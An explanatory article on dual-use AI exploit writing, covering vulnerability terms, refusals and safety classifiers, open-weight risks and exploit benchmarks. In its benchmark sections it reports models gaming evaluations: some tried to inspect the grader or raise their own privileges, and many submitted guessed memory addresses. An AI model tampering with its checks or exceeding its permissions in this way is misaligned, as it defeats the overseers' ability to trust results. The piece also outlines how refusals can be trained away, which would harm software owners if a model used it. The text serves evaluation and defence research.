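# AI-Written Exploit Code: Dual-Use Risk and How Offensive Skill Differs from General Coding Skill

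## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the models that write them

An exploit is code, or a crafted input, that uses a flaw in a program to do something the program's owner has forbidden, such as reading protected data or running other software on the machine. Security professionals write exploits to test whether a system would withstand an attack, and attackers write them to break in. Exploit writing is therefore dual use, and the same code often serves both purposes. AI models can now write exploits too, and in 2026 the strongest models became good enough at it that their developers began to restrict who could use this capability.

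### The life of a flaw

Most of the vocabulary comes from the work of finding and fixing flaws. To illustrate it, imagine a program called Bookdesk, which small public libraries use to track loans. One library can send its catalogue to another as a file, which Bookdesk then reads. Bookdesk sets aside a fixed amount of memory for each title but doesn't check the title's length, because the programmer assumed that no title would ever need more. If a title is too long, the excess spills into memory that Bookdesk uses for something else. One day a librarian loads a catalogue that lists a seventeenth-century pamphlet with a title half a page long, and Bookdesk crashes.

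Whether the missing check is a vulnerability or just a bug depends on what it lets people do. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, defines a vulnerability in its widely used *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. No library has a written rule that a stranger's catalogue must not bring down the loans desk, but every library would agree to one. The missing check is a vulnerability because the file comes from outside. It would be a nuisance if only the librarian could cause the crash, at her own keyboard.

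Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw that was unknown, at least to the finder. It can be a planned search, or it can start, as here, when someone notices a problem. Bookdesk's flaw is currently a zero-day because the maker has not issued a fix, and in this case does not know that it needs to. The term has more than one meaning. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use it for vulnerabilities that nobody had discovered before. CERT/CC avoids the term because it is so hard to define.

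In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the librarian privately reports the flaw to the company that makes Bookdesk and gives it time to fix it before she tells anyone else. This used to be called "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC recounts that people disagreed about what was irresponsible. Software companies objected to publishing a flaw before a fix existed, while the people who found flaws objected to how long fixes took. A deadline is one way to settle this dispute. Anthropic's deadline for flaws that its models find is 90 plus 45 days after the report. CERT/CC has seen companies new to such reports go through something like the stages of grief, starting with denial.

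The librarian's letter comes with a small catalogue file that contains one extremely long title. Anyone who opens the file in Bookdesk will see the crash. The file is a proof of concept. It shows that the vulnerability is real and that outside input can reach it, but it doesn't steal anything.

An exploit for the same vulnerability would take much more work. The surplus text would have to leave Bookdesk running in a state the attacker chose, rather than crash it. Researchers describe the steps toward a full exploit as a ladder. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, set out one version in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The lowest rungs are reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The next are reading and writing the program's memory at will, and then controlling which instructions it carries out. The top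 rung is arbitrary code execution, which the *Cyber Glossary* of the Isle of Man's Cyber Security Centre defines as an attacker's ability to execute any command they choose on the target.

Exploit development means turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit, and it can fail even after discovery has succeeded. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that Anthropic's model found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that isolates cloud customers who share a computer. Crashing the host computer through that flaw would have been easy, but the model could not produce a working exploit. People often use "exploit" more broadly, and CERT/CC includes code that merely demonstrates a vulnerability. The narrower sense is more useful for judging AI models, because a model that can crash Bookdesk may be far from able to take it over.

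The company now adds the missing check, perhaps a single line of code, and releases a new version. This fix, or patch, protects only the copies that are updated. CERT/CC therefore separates a product from its instances, the individual copies in use. Bookdesk the product is now fixed, but a branch library that hasn't updated its copy since the spring is still vulnerable. A branch that had switched off catalogue imports was never exposed. How long copies stay vulnerable depends on the kind of software. CERT/CC notes that providers of online services can often update most customers quickly, while software on people's own machines stays unpatched until someone installs the update, and some connected devices need new firmware or even physical replacement.

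Carlini and colleagues call a vulnerability an N-day when it is known but few people have installed the fix. This is a difficult time for defenders because anyone who studies a public fix may learn where the flaw was. Delays can also begin well before a fix is released. In April 2026, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic's model had found, partly because human experts had to check the most serious findings before Anthropic reported them.

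### Malware and penetration tests

Malware is software that attackers use to compromise a system, and as CERT/CC points out, not all of it involves exploits. Suppose a criminal emails libraries a fake Bookdesk update that scrambles their loan records and demands money to unscramble them. If a librarian installs it, she gives it the permission it needs, so the attack works even if Bookdesk has no flaws. An exploit also need not be malware. A researcher might write one that opens the loan records, prints a single line as evidence and stops.

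Penetration testers attack systems at the owners' request. The *Advent Glossary* (2018) from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre defines a penetration test as an authorised test of a network or system that looks for weaknesses "so that they can be fixed". A county might hire a firm to break into its libraries' Bookdesk servers, and the firm's exploit could match a criminal's line for line. The firm has the owner's permission, but that permission is recorded in a contract and can't be seen in the code.

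AI developers run into the same difficulty with skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms build the most advanced models, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that the ability to identify a vulnerability helps an attacker to exploit it and a defender to patch it first. So developers also consider uplift, which is what a model adds to what a person could already do with existing tools. A model gives a lot of uplift to a novice who could never have turned a crash into a working exploit alone, but little to a specialist who would soon have done so anyway. Several firms have promised extra precautions once uplift becomes "significant" or "material", but the Forum concedes that nobody has settled how much that is.

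### Coding agents

A large language model on its own only produces text, which may include code. A coding agent is a model combined with ordinary software that lets it act on a computer. The model reads some files and writes a command. The software runs the command and returns the result, which may be an error message, and the model uses that to decide what to try next. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the agent finishes or hits a limit. To fix Bookdesk, an agent would load the long title, see the crash, add a length check and load the title again. It would use the same loop to look for vulnerabilities in Bookdesk.

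Carlini and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind the findings above, by placing a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection. They gave the model a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability and left it to work. In a typical attempt, the model read the code, guessed where a vulnerability might be and ran the program to check. It then either reported that it had found nothing or produced a bug report and a proof of concept. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy then filtered out reports that were correct but trivial.

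Finding vulnerabilities with a model works as a search over many runs. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious one cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit most of a small set of published flaws when given their descriptions.

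### Refusals, classifiers and open weights

To keep a model from helping attackers, a developer can train it to refuse, meaning that the model itself decides not to carry out a request. The developer can also add a safety classifier, a second AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, regardless of what the main model would have done. Anthropic uses classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5. When they detect a request about cybersecurity or a few other sensitive subjects, an older, weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that harmless requests would sometimes trigger the switch.

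A model can refuse a request itself, or an outside safeguard such as a classifier can block it, and the two look much the same to a user. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports figures that help separate them. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced security requests, which included exploit development. With the outside safeguards switched off, it completed 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. These requests were of the most sensitive sort, so the figures are a poor guide to how often Sol refuses routine security work. They do show that the model may still refuse a defender who gets past the classifier.

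OpenAI offers the less restricted options only through verified access, after checking who users are and what work they do. There was demand for this access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) described high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models.

All these controls work best when the model runs on its developer's own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download, run and modify it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that once the weights have spread, the developer has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. The download does not include a classifier that runs on the developer's servers, and anyone able to modify the model can try to train away its refusals.

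There are arguments on the other side. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that publishes its models' weights, says that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The largest open models also cost money to run, even when they are free to download. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) notes that companies often need more technical expertise to use such models and have to rent AI chips to host them.

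### The models of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually strong at computer security. Anthropic offered it only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that on 9 June the company launched two products built on one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with the classifiers in place, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the later Claude Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks.

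OpenAI opened GPT‑5.6 Sol to a small number of companies on 26 June, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026). In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol could identify bugs and the building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a complete exploit by itself. OpenAI released GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a version of Sol with further training in security work, to approved users on 10 August.

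Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI judged it well behind the leading American models at developing exploits and on a cyber range, a simulated network where a model attempts a whole attack from first entry to final goal. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training, and the company says it removed cyber-related data from the training material.

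By December 2026, newer models had surpassed most of these. Anthropic's strongest are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* again describes the two as one underlying model, with the Fable version adding safeguards that activate on certain tasks. Their main competitors are Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra line and Google's Gemini 4. Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra's release in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing.

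## Why exploit code cannot be made safe the way ordinary code can

Programmers know how to make ordinary code safe, even if they often fail to do it. They decide what a program should do, then read and test the code until they are confident that it does the job and has no vulnerabilities. NIST's *software assurance* entry, in the glossary of the US standards agency, gives this confidence its official name. The same method fails for exploits, and the argument for why has four premises:

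1. Ordinary code is safe when it does what its owner wants and has no flaws, and reading and testing can check both.
2. An exploit works only if it gets another program to break its own rules.
3. So making an exploit more correct and more reliable makes it more dangerous.
4. Whether running it does harm depends on the target and on authorisation, meaning permission from the system's owner, and neither of these is in the code.

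If these four premises are true, a reviewer can establish that an exploit works, but can't establish from the code alone that it is safe to hand over. All four need some narrowing, but the conclusion mostly holds.

### The library catalogue

Bookdesk, the imaginary library program, now gives each reader a web page listing the books they have borrowed. The page's address ends in the reader's number. One reader mistypes the last digit of hers and gets a neighbour's record, which shows his home address and the two books on divorce law he has borrowed. Bookdesk had checked that she was signed in, but not that the record was hers.

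The developer adds the missing check and then writes a regression test, a short piece of code that tries to reproduce an old failure to make sure it hasn't come back. The test signs in as one reader, requests another reader's record, and passes if Bookdesk denies the request. The same test retrieves the record if someone runs it against a library that still uses last year's version.

An attacker who wanted the neighbour's record would also sign in as one reader and request another's, and the request could be identical to the developer's. The developer sends it to a test copy filled with invented readers, while the attacker sends it to a working library's system. The county's penetration tester also sends it to that working system, but under contract. If the developer carelessly points the test at a real library, it may expose a real person's borrowing, even though the test itself is unchanged.

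Flaws like this one are common. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a 2023 advisory from the Australian and American security agencies ACSC, CISA and NSA, links them to a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million financial files at one US organisation. The agencies recommend testing web applications as users with different levels of access, which means trying what an attacker would try.

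Software makers have long known that a test for a security flaw can double as an attack. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a new test and learn how to trigger the flaw it checks for. Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs*, in the version that came with Firefox 149, forbade developers to publish such a test until the fixed browser had been out for at least four weeks, because "we don't want to 0-day ourselves". By November 2026 Mozilla had relaxed the rule, saying that AI tools often made the precaution not worth the effort. This is presumably because an attacker with such a tool can work out the test from the fix. Developers now hold a test back only if the flaw is unusually hard to spot in the fix or unusually hard to trigger.

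### What reading and testing can check

The claim that ordinary code can be made safe needs qualifying, because passing ordinary tests is weak evidence of security. Those tests rarely include hostile input. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) asked four open-weight models to write short programs, without mentioning security. Of the programs that worked, 29.2% failed the security tests.

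The safety of ordinary code also depends partly on information that isn't in the code. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, found that AI coding agents rarely prevent flaws when the defence is an unstated policy, such as who may see which data. A reviewer could read every line of Bookdesk without learning that the list of books is public and the list of loans is private, so someone who knows libraries has to supply that policy.

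So the contrast with exploits is less clear than the premise implies, but the rule that loans are private is the same every day and in every branch. The developer can write it as a test once and run that test on every later version. Permission to attack varies with the target and the date. A contract might cover one county server for two weeks in March. Running the same exploit the day after the contract ends is a crime, and a test of the code could not detect the difference because the code has not changed.

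### Ordinary tools that do harm

Plenty of ordinary code is dual use too. The encryption in a backup program can also lock a victim's files for ransom. Remote-administration software lets a technician or a thief control a computer from another city. A web scraper, which downloads many pages automatically, can serve a researcher or someone harvesting personal details.

In 2018, police in Nova Scotia arrested a 19-year-old who had used a scraper on a website with almost the same flaw as Bookdesk's. The province kept files from freedom-of-information requests online, and Truro Daily News reported that anyone could open the next file by changing the number at the end of the web address. The breach affected about 7,000 documents, about 300 of which held personal information. A government employee found the weakness by typing in a wrong address. By then the teenager had downloaded thousands of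 the documents with what The Coast described as a simple web scraper, assuming that they were public. Fifteen officers came to his family's home. According to Global News, police then dropped the case because they found no criminal intent.

The case weakens the idea that exploits are a special kind of code, since the scraper was ordinary code and its legality was just as hard to judge from the file. It also adds to the fourth premise, because target and permission didn't settle the matter and police had to ask what the teenager believed he was doing.

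Anthropic's sorting of security requests for its Fable 5 model also complicates the argument, because it does not treat exploits as the worst kind of code. The company is stricter about remote-access trojans and encryption for extortion than about exploit development, because it judges that those two offer far more to attackers than to defenders.

The second premise picks out a narrower class of code, which works only by breaking a system's rules. A backup program can encrypt every file on a disk without breaking any rule, provided that the owner asked for it and keeps the key. The technician's remote session and the researcher's scraper can also do their whole job within the rules. An exploit cannot, even when a penetration tester runs it under a signed contract, because it succeeds only when the server does something its own rules forbid. The owner has agreed to the attempt, but the server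 is still supposed to show readers only their own loans, and the test is meant to break that rule.

A developer can often give an ordinary tool features that favour legitimate use, such as a prompt that asks the computer's user to accept a remote session. It is hard to think of an equivalent for an exploit, because an exploit that complied with the target's access checks would not work.

### Harmless demonstrations and test copies

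An exploit can stop early, as the researcher's does after printing one line of the loan records, and running it is then close to harmless. But most of the work in an exploit usually goes into getting past the rules, so someone who has the code can often easily replace the harmless ending with a harmful one.

Running exploits on test copies gives better protection, and researchers do it routinely. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026) tested AI models on 430 tasks built from vulnerable software. To grade many of the exploits, the researchers hid a random secret in a vulnerable copy of a program and in a patched one. An exploit passed if it retrieved the secret from the vulnerable copy but not from the patched one. The models worked on a network with no internet access, so successful attacks did not reach anyone's real data.

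When an exploit is tested on an isolated network, the safety comes from the network, so it is lost when someone copies the file. A passed test is a reason to worry less about ordinary code, but it makes an exploit more valuable to a thief, who then knows that it works and on which version of the target software.

Developers can restrict a tool to test environments, but anyone who has the source code can remove the restriction, and researchers commonly publish their code so that others can reproduce the work. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (2025), a review of 71 papers on software that writes exploits and security tests, identifies this problem. Only five of the 71 papers mentioned misuse or other ethical concerns.

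Keeping the source private would help, but it would make defenders' work harder. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes security research as a field that depends on publishing exploits and hacking tools, which penetration testers also use. When the code-sharing site GitHub removed exploit code for Microsoft's Exchange mail server in 2021, many security researchers objected. They were suspicious partly because Microsoft owns GitHub, but they also thought the site was being too restrictive with tools that defenders need.

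### Reliability

The third premise, that a better exploit is more dangerous, is true for attackers. Suppose an exploit for Bookdesk works one time in twenty and crashes the server the other nineteen. An attacker who uses it will probably attract attention, and needs enough skill to tell what went wrong. Anthropic applies similar reasoning when it grades jailbreaks, or ways of getting a model past its safeguards. A jailbreak gets a lower score if it yields many outputs and only some of them work, because the attacker still has to supply the expert judgement.

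For the county's penetration tester, though, the unreliable exploit is the more dangerous one, because it would take the libraries offline nineteen times to prove a single point. A reliable exploit does less accidental damage, so careful programming does make an exploit safer in one sense, but only for people who have agreed to be attacked. It leaves everyone else worse off because it reduces the skill an attacker needs and the chance that a defender notices.

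Another objection is that much harm needs no exploit. Someone who wants the neighbour's loan record could phone the library and pretend to be him. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, found that AI-driven attacks on people, such as phishing and deepfakes, were already happening on a large scale, while most AI-driven attacks on software had appeared only in research. That balance may have shifted since. The objection doesn't contradict the four premises, but it does limit how much safety anyone would gain by controlling exploits perfectly.

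### A difference of degree

Given these objections, the difference between exploits and ordinary code seems to be a matter of degree. Proofs of concept that only crash a program are near the less dangerous end, and they mostly help the people who have to fix it. Saebo and colleagues cite a 2016 flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. A proof of concept for the flaw causes a crash and gives an attacker little else, while a public exploit for it gives remote control of the server.

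They rated proofs of concept on a four-level scale by how much more work it would take to misuse them. Level 1 code only shows that input can reach the flaw, while level 4 code achieves the forbidden result or would after a trivial change. They then gave two open-weight models proofs of concept from every level, asked for finished exploits, and compared the results with runs in which the models had no proof of concept.

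| Level of the proof of concept | Model | Exploits without it | Exploits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| 3 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 4 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

The level 4 results are close to true by definition, since those proofs of concept were almost exploits already. Level 3 is more informative, because the models still had real work to do and the head start helped both. At level 1, neither model produced a working exploit. This is weak evidence that a bare crash provides little useful information, because those twelve vulnerabilities may simply have been hard to exploit.

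People also find it hard to judge where a piece of code falls on the scale. Three security experts rated each proof of concept, and any two of them chose the same level only about half the time. They agreed 82% of the time on whether it belonged in the upper or lower half of the scale.

Turning Bookdesk's long-title crash into control of the computer could take an expert weeks or prove impossible. The reader-number flaw needs no further development, because the one request that proves it also reads the neighbour's record, every time and with no special skill. The four premises apply almost in full to that request and to any other finished, reliable exploit, but only loosely to the crash.

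### Insecure code written by accident

AI can also introduce vulnerabilities into ordinary code by accident, a separate problem that is easy to confuse with this one. For example, a model asked to write a loans page may leave out the check on whose record a reader can see. Fixing this flaw brings the program closer to what its owner wanted, so improving the code usually also makes it safer.

Better models seem to make fewer of these mistakes, at least on small tasks. Al Mamun and Uddin tested models on 119 short exercises in five programming languages. With plain prompts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote code that was both working and secure 81.2% of the time, compared with 49% to 55% for the four smaller open-weight models. When they gave Sonnet descriptions of likely weaknesses and had it test and repair its own code, the figure rose to 92.1%.

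Results are worse on larger tasks. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. Some tasks required thousands of lines of code, and the instructions never mentioned security. Six leading models produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. The models did best on memory errors like the one behind Bookdesk's crash, where 34.3% of attempts were working and secure, compared with 18.3% on access control, which covers the reader-number flaw. Checking the length of a title is part of writing good code, and a capable model often does it unasked, whereas deciding who may see a loan record takes some thought about how people will use and abuse the program.

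Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) is more pessimistic. The company, which sells security testing, has tracked more than 100 models and reports that they pass 56% of its security tests on average, and that this rate has barely changed as models got better at coding. The best recent result was 68%, for GPT‑5.5. An average over many models can hide progress by the best ones, but the result is evidence against the claim that models automatically write more secure code as their coding improves.

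Security instructions do help, however. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task asking for code that was secure as well as working, GPT‑5.6 Sol's share of working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two of the other three models they retested gained 16 or 17 percentage points, while the fourth, DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro, barely improved. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5's rate of correct and secure code on a test of web applications rose from 0.61 to 0.82 when the prompt named the risks to avoid. Earlier published results for the same comparison showed a smaller rise, from 0.56 to 0.69.

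Adding an instruction to the prompt cannot make exploit code safe. If a model complies with a request for an exploit that is correct, tidy and free of side effects, the result is more useful to attackers as well as to security testers.

The two problems overlap in security testing. Every security test that Wu and colleagues used replays a proof-of-concept attack on the finished program. They suggest training models to write such tests for their own code and then patch whatever fails. A model trained this way should learn to leave fewer security holes in a loans page by practising small attacks on its own code.

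## How exploit-writing ability is measured

Suppose an AI model is given the source code of Bookdesk, the imaginary library program, and asked to exploit the flaw in how it handles titles. The model produces a catalogue file that crashes Bookdesk. Until recently, many tests of AI hacking skill would have counted that as a success. Lee and Brumley (2026) object in *ExploitBench* that crashing a program and taking it over require different skills. A fuzzer, a tool that feeds random inputs to a program, can crash it without any understanding of how it works.

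A test that counts crashes can overrate a model that is good at crashing programs, because some crashes can't be turned into exploits. It also misses some of the most important flaws, such as Bookdesk's reader-number flaw, because they may not cause a crash.

### Tests that became too easy

*CyberGym* (2025) is one of these crash-counting tests. The model gets a description of a known vulnerability and the program's code from before the fix, and has to write an input that triggers the vulnerability. The test has 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects. An input passes if it crashes the old version but not the fixed one, which filters out many crashes with other causes.

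Lee and Brumley give 20% as the best score in CyberGym's original results. A year later the test was close to useless for comparing the top models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and treats CyberGym as essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score about as high as possible. The highest possible score is below 100% because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right vulnerability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 leaves CyberGym out because it is saturated.

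Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles from four professional-level hacking competitions. In each puzzle, the organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the contestant has to break in and read it. A flag is better evidence than a crash because a model can't produce the string without getting at it somehow. But the puzzle's author makes sure there is a way in, which an attacker can't count on in real software. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Mythos was the first model to complete every Cybench task.

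The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own, harder puzzles. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it knew of no public exploit test hard enough for the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company instead had the model find and exploit new vulnerabilities, which yields impressive examples but makes results hard to compare. Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out within weeks.

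### ExploitBench

ExploitBench uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws, so the tasks resemble work that experts get paid for.

The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and a short description of the flaw and the fix, so the test measures exploit development without vulnerability discovery. V8's usual defences stay on, including a sandbox that isolates the memory holding a web page's data. Each attempt can last up to 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking followed by one action. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than hours or dollars so that a slow server or a high price wouldn't lower a model's score.

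The model can earn credit for up to 16 capabilities in five tiers, each capability checked separately, rather than a single pass or fail. The table below splits the top tier in two and shows how many of the 41 vulnerabilities each model reached each tier on in at least one of three attempts.

| Outcome | Mythos Preview | GPT‑5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
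| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
| Gained a foothold in memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Reached beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controlled which instruction ran next | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the test stopped at the second row, Opus 4.7 would look about two-thirds as capable as Mythos Preview, but in the last row it scores 0 to Mythos Preview's 18. The first row is almost uninformative because the fix shows which lines were faulty. Scores in the second row are also slightly inflated, because many fixes come with a regression test that already triggers the flaw, like the Firefox tests that Mozilla used to hold back.

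Lee and Brumley also ran every model with extra prompts to continue if it went a long time without submitting anything or stopped before its turns ran out. With these prompts, Mythos Preview reached the highest level, arbitrary code execution, on 16 vulnerabilities instead of 18. Some of the vulnerabilities differed between the two sets of runs, and Cheng and colleagues count 21 of 41 across both. Other models' results changed more. GPT‑5.5 went from 13 footholds inside the sandbox to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. When GPT‑5.5 worked inside OpenAI's own coding tool, it completed one full exploit. The surrounding software can change a score by a fair amount, but in these runs changing the model had a much larger effect.

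The weaker models' failed runs stalled at many different points rather than clustering at the 300-turn limit, so Lee and Brumley don't think the limit was too low for them. Mythos Preview had the same 300-turn limit, and its attempts cost about $204 each on average.

#### Catching cheats

Models trained to score well sometimes find ways to pass a test without doing the task, and hacking tests are more prone to this than most. ExploitBench's grader is an ordinary program, so a model can't pass by writing a persuasive argument. To check whether an exploit can read forbidden memory, the grader puts a random secret there and requires the exploit to return it. It repeats the check three times with the memory rearranged, and the exploit has to succeed every time. To check for arbitrary code execution, the grader requires the exploit to make V8 perform a small, harmless action with a random label.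 A web page has no legitimate way to cause that action.

Lee and Brumley then audited 615 runs and found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, which the model had copied from an earlier run or guessed. All 429 failed once the grader rearranged the memory. In 19 cases, a model tried to inspect the grader or give itself more privileges on the machine, but none of these attempts succeeded.

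Memorisation is harder to exclude. The 41 flaws are public and people have written about how to exploit them, so a model could have read a solution in training. Rearranging the memory defeats a solution copied word for word, but it can't show whether a model remembers the general approach. Lee and Brumley saw models drawing on general techniques, as a human researcher would, and don't claim to have ruled out more than word-for-word copying. One case counts strongly against pure recall, because Mythos Preview exploited a 2023 flaw by an unpublished route. Lee had once discussed that route in private with the writer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated.

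The score still doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed. An exploit passes if it works three times on one exact version of V8, whereas an attacker may have to guess the version and get only one try. The model also doesn't have to hide from security software or use the access it gains.

ExploitBench was still in use at the end of 2026. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (November 2026), a paper on long exploitation tasks, separately reports the share of runs that escape the sandbox, because several publicly available models reach its boundary but struggle to get past it.

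### ExploitGym

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets with a few very hard targets. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures how many vulnerabilities a model can exploit in a much larger and more mixed set. The set contains 898 vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

For each one, the model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. In Bookdesk's case, the input would be the librarian's catalogue file, so the model starts roughly where a CyberGym task ends. The model has two hours to turn the input into an exploit against a running copy of the program. To succeed, it must submit a freshly generated secret that the researchers place on the target machine, where only code with forbidden privileges can read it.

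Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT‑5.5 on 120. The older GPT‑5.4 managed 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 15.

#### Secrets taken by another route

These totals exclude runs in which the model obtained the secret by exploiting a different flaw from the one in the task. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 runs, 69 of them this way, and Opus 4.6 did so in 36 runs, 21 of them this way. Usually the model found a more useful flaw nearby while analyzing the given one. Occasionally it abandoned the given flaw as hopeless and searched for a new one elsewhere in the program.

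Wang and colleagues exclude these captures from the main score. Old versions of software often contain flaws that are easier to exploit than the chosen one, and a model may already know about them, so counting these captures would make the tasks unequal. Excluding them also helps a defender who wants to know how serious one particular flaw is. But an attacker can use any flaw that works, and a model that finds its own has discovered a flaw as well as exploited it. The count of 226 is arguably the better measure of what an attacker could do with the model.

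Wang and colleagues used AI agents to judge which flaw each exploit used, based on the record of the run. They checked these judges against human experts on 58 runs. A judge based on GPT‑5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, and one based on Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In both of its errors, the Opus judge accepted an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw. Both judges assessed most runs, and humans settled disagreements, but only the Opus judge assessed the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The figure of 157 may therefore be slightly too high, though an error rate of 2 in 58 wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

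#### Tasks that nobody can solve

Nobody knows exactly how many of the 898 tasks can be solved. Wang and colleagues collected reported and reproduced flaws, many of them crashes from automated fuzzing, and no one has ever written a full exploit for most of these. In correspondence with Epoch AI, they estimated that 60–70% of the tasks allow arbitrary code execution when the standard defences are off. Epoch AI therefore treats 65%, or about 584 tasks, as the maximum score. On that basis, Mythos Preview solved 27% of the solvable tasks, or 17% of the whole set. All the models together solved 239 tasks, including in some runs with more time, so well over half of the estimated 584 were still unsolved in May.

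Failures are also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and in the transcripts it often stopped early after concluding that the flaw could not be exploited. That conclusion would be correct in perhaps a third of the tasks.

#### Time and defences

The two-hour limit holds back the strongest models most. In a separate trial with six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks at the end.

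The main results, unlike ExploitBench's, also come from programs with their standard defences off. When the researchers turned the defences on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved, Mythos Preview's successes dropped from 157 to 45, GPT‑5.5's from 120 to 21, and Opus 4.6's to zero. Those defences, which mostly hide where things are in memory or isolate parts of it, still stop most AI-written exploits.

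### Simulated theft

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its code, so the damage from a flaw can be measured in money. Anthropic developed SCONE-bench with two research fellowship programmes to measure exploits this way. The model receives a contract's code, has to find a vulnerability without a hint, and then writes an exploit that takes the contract's funds in a local simulation.

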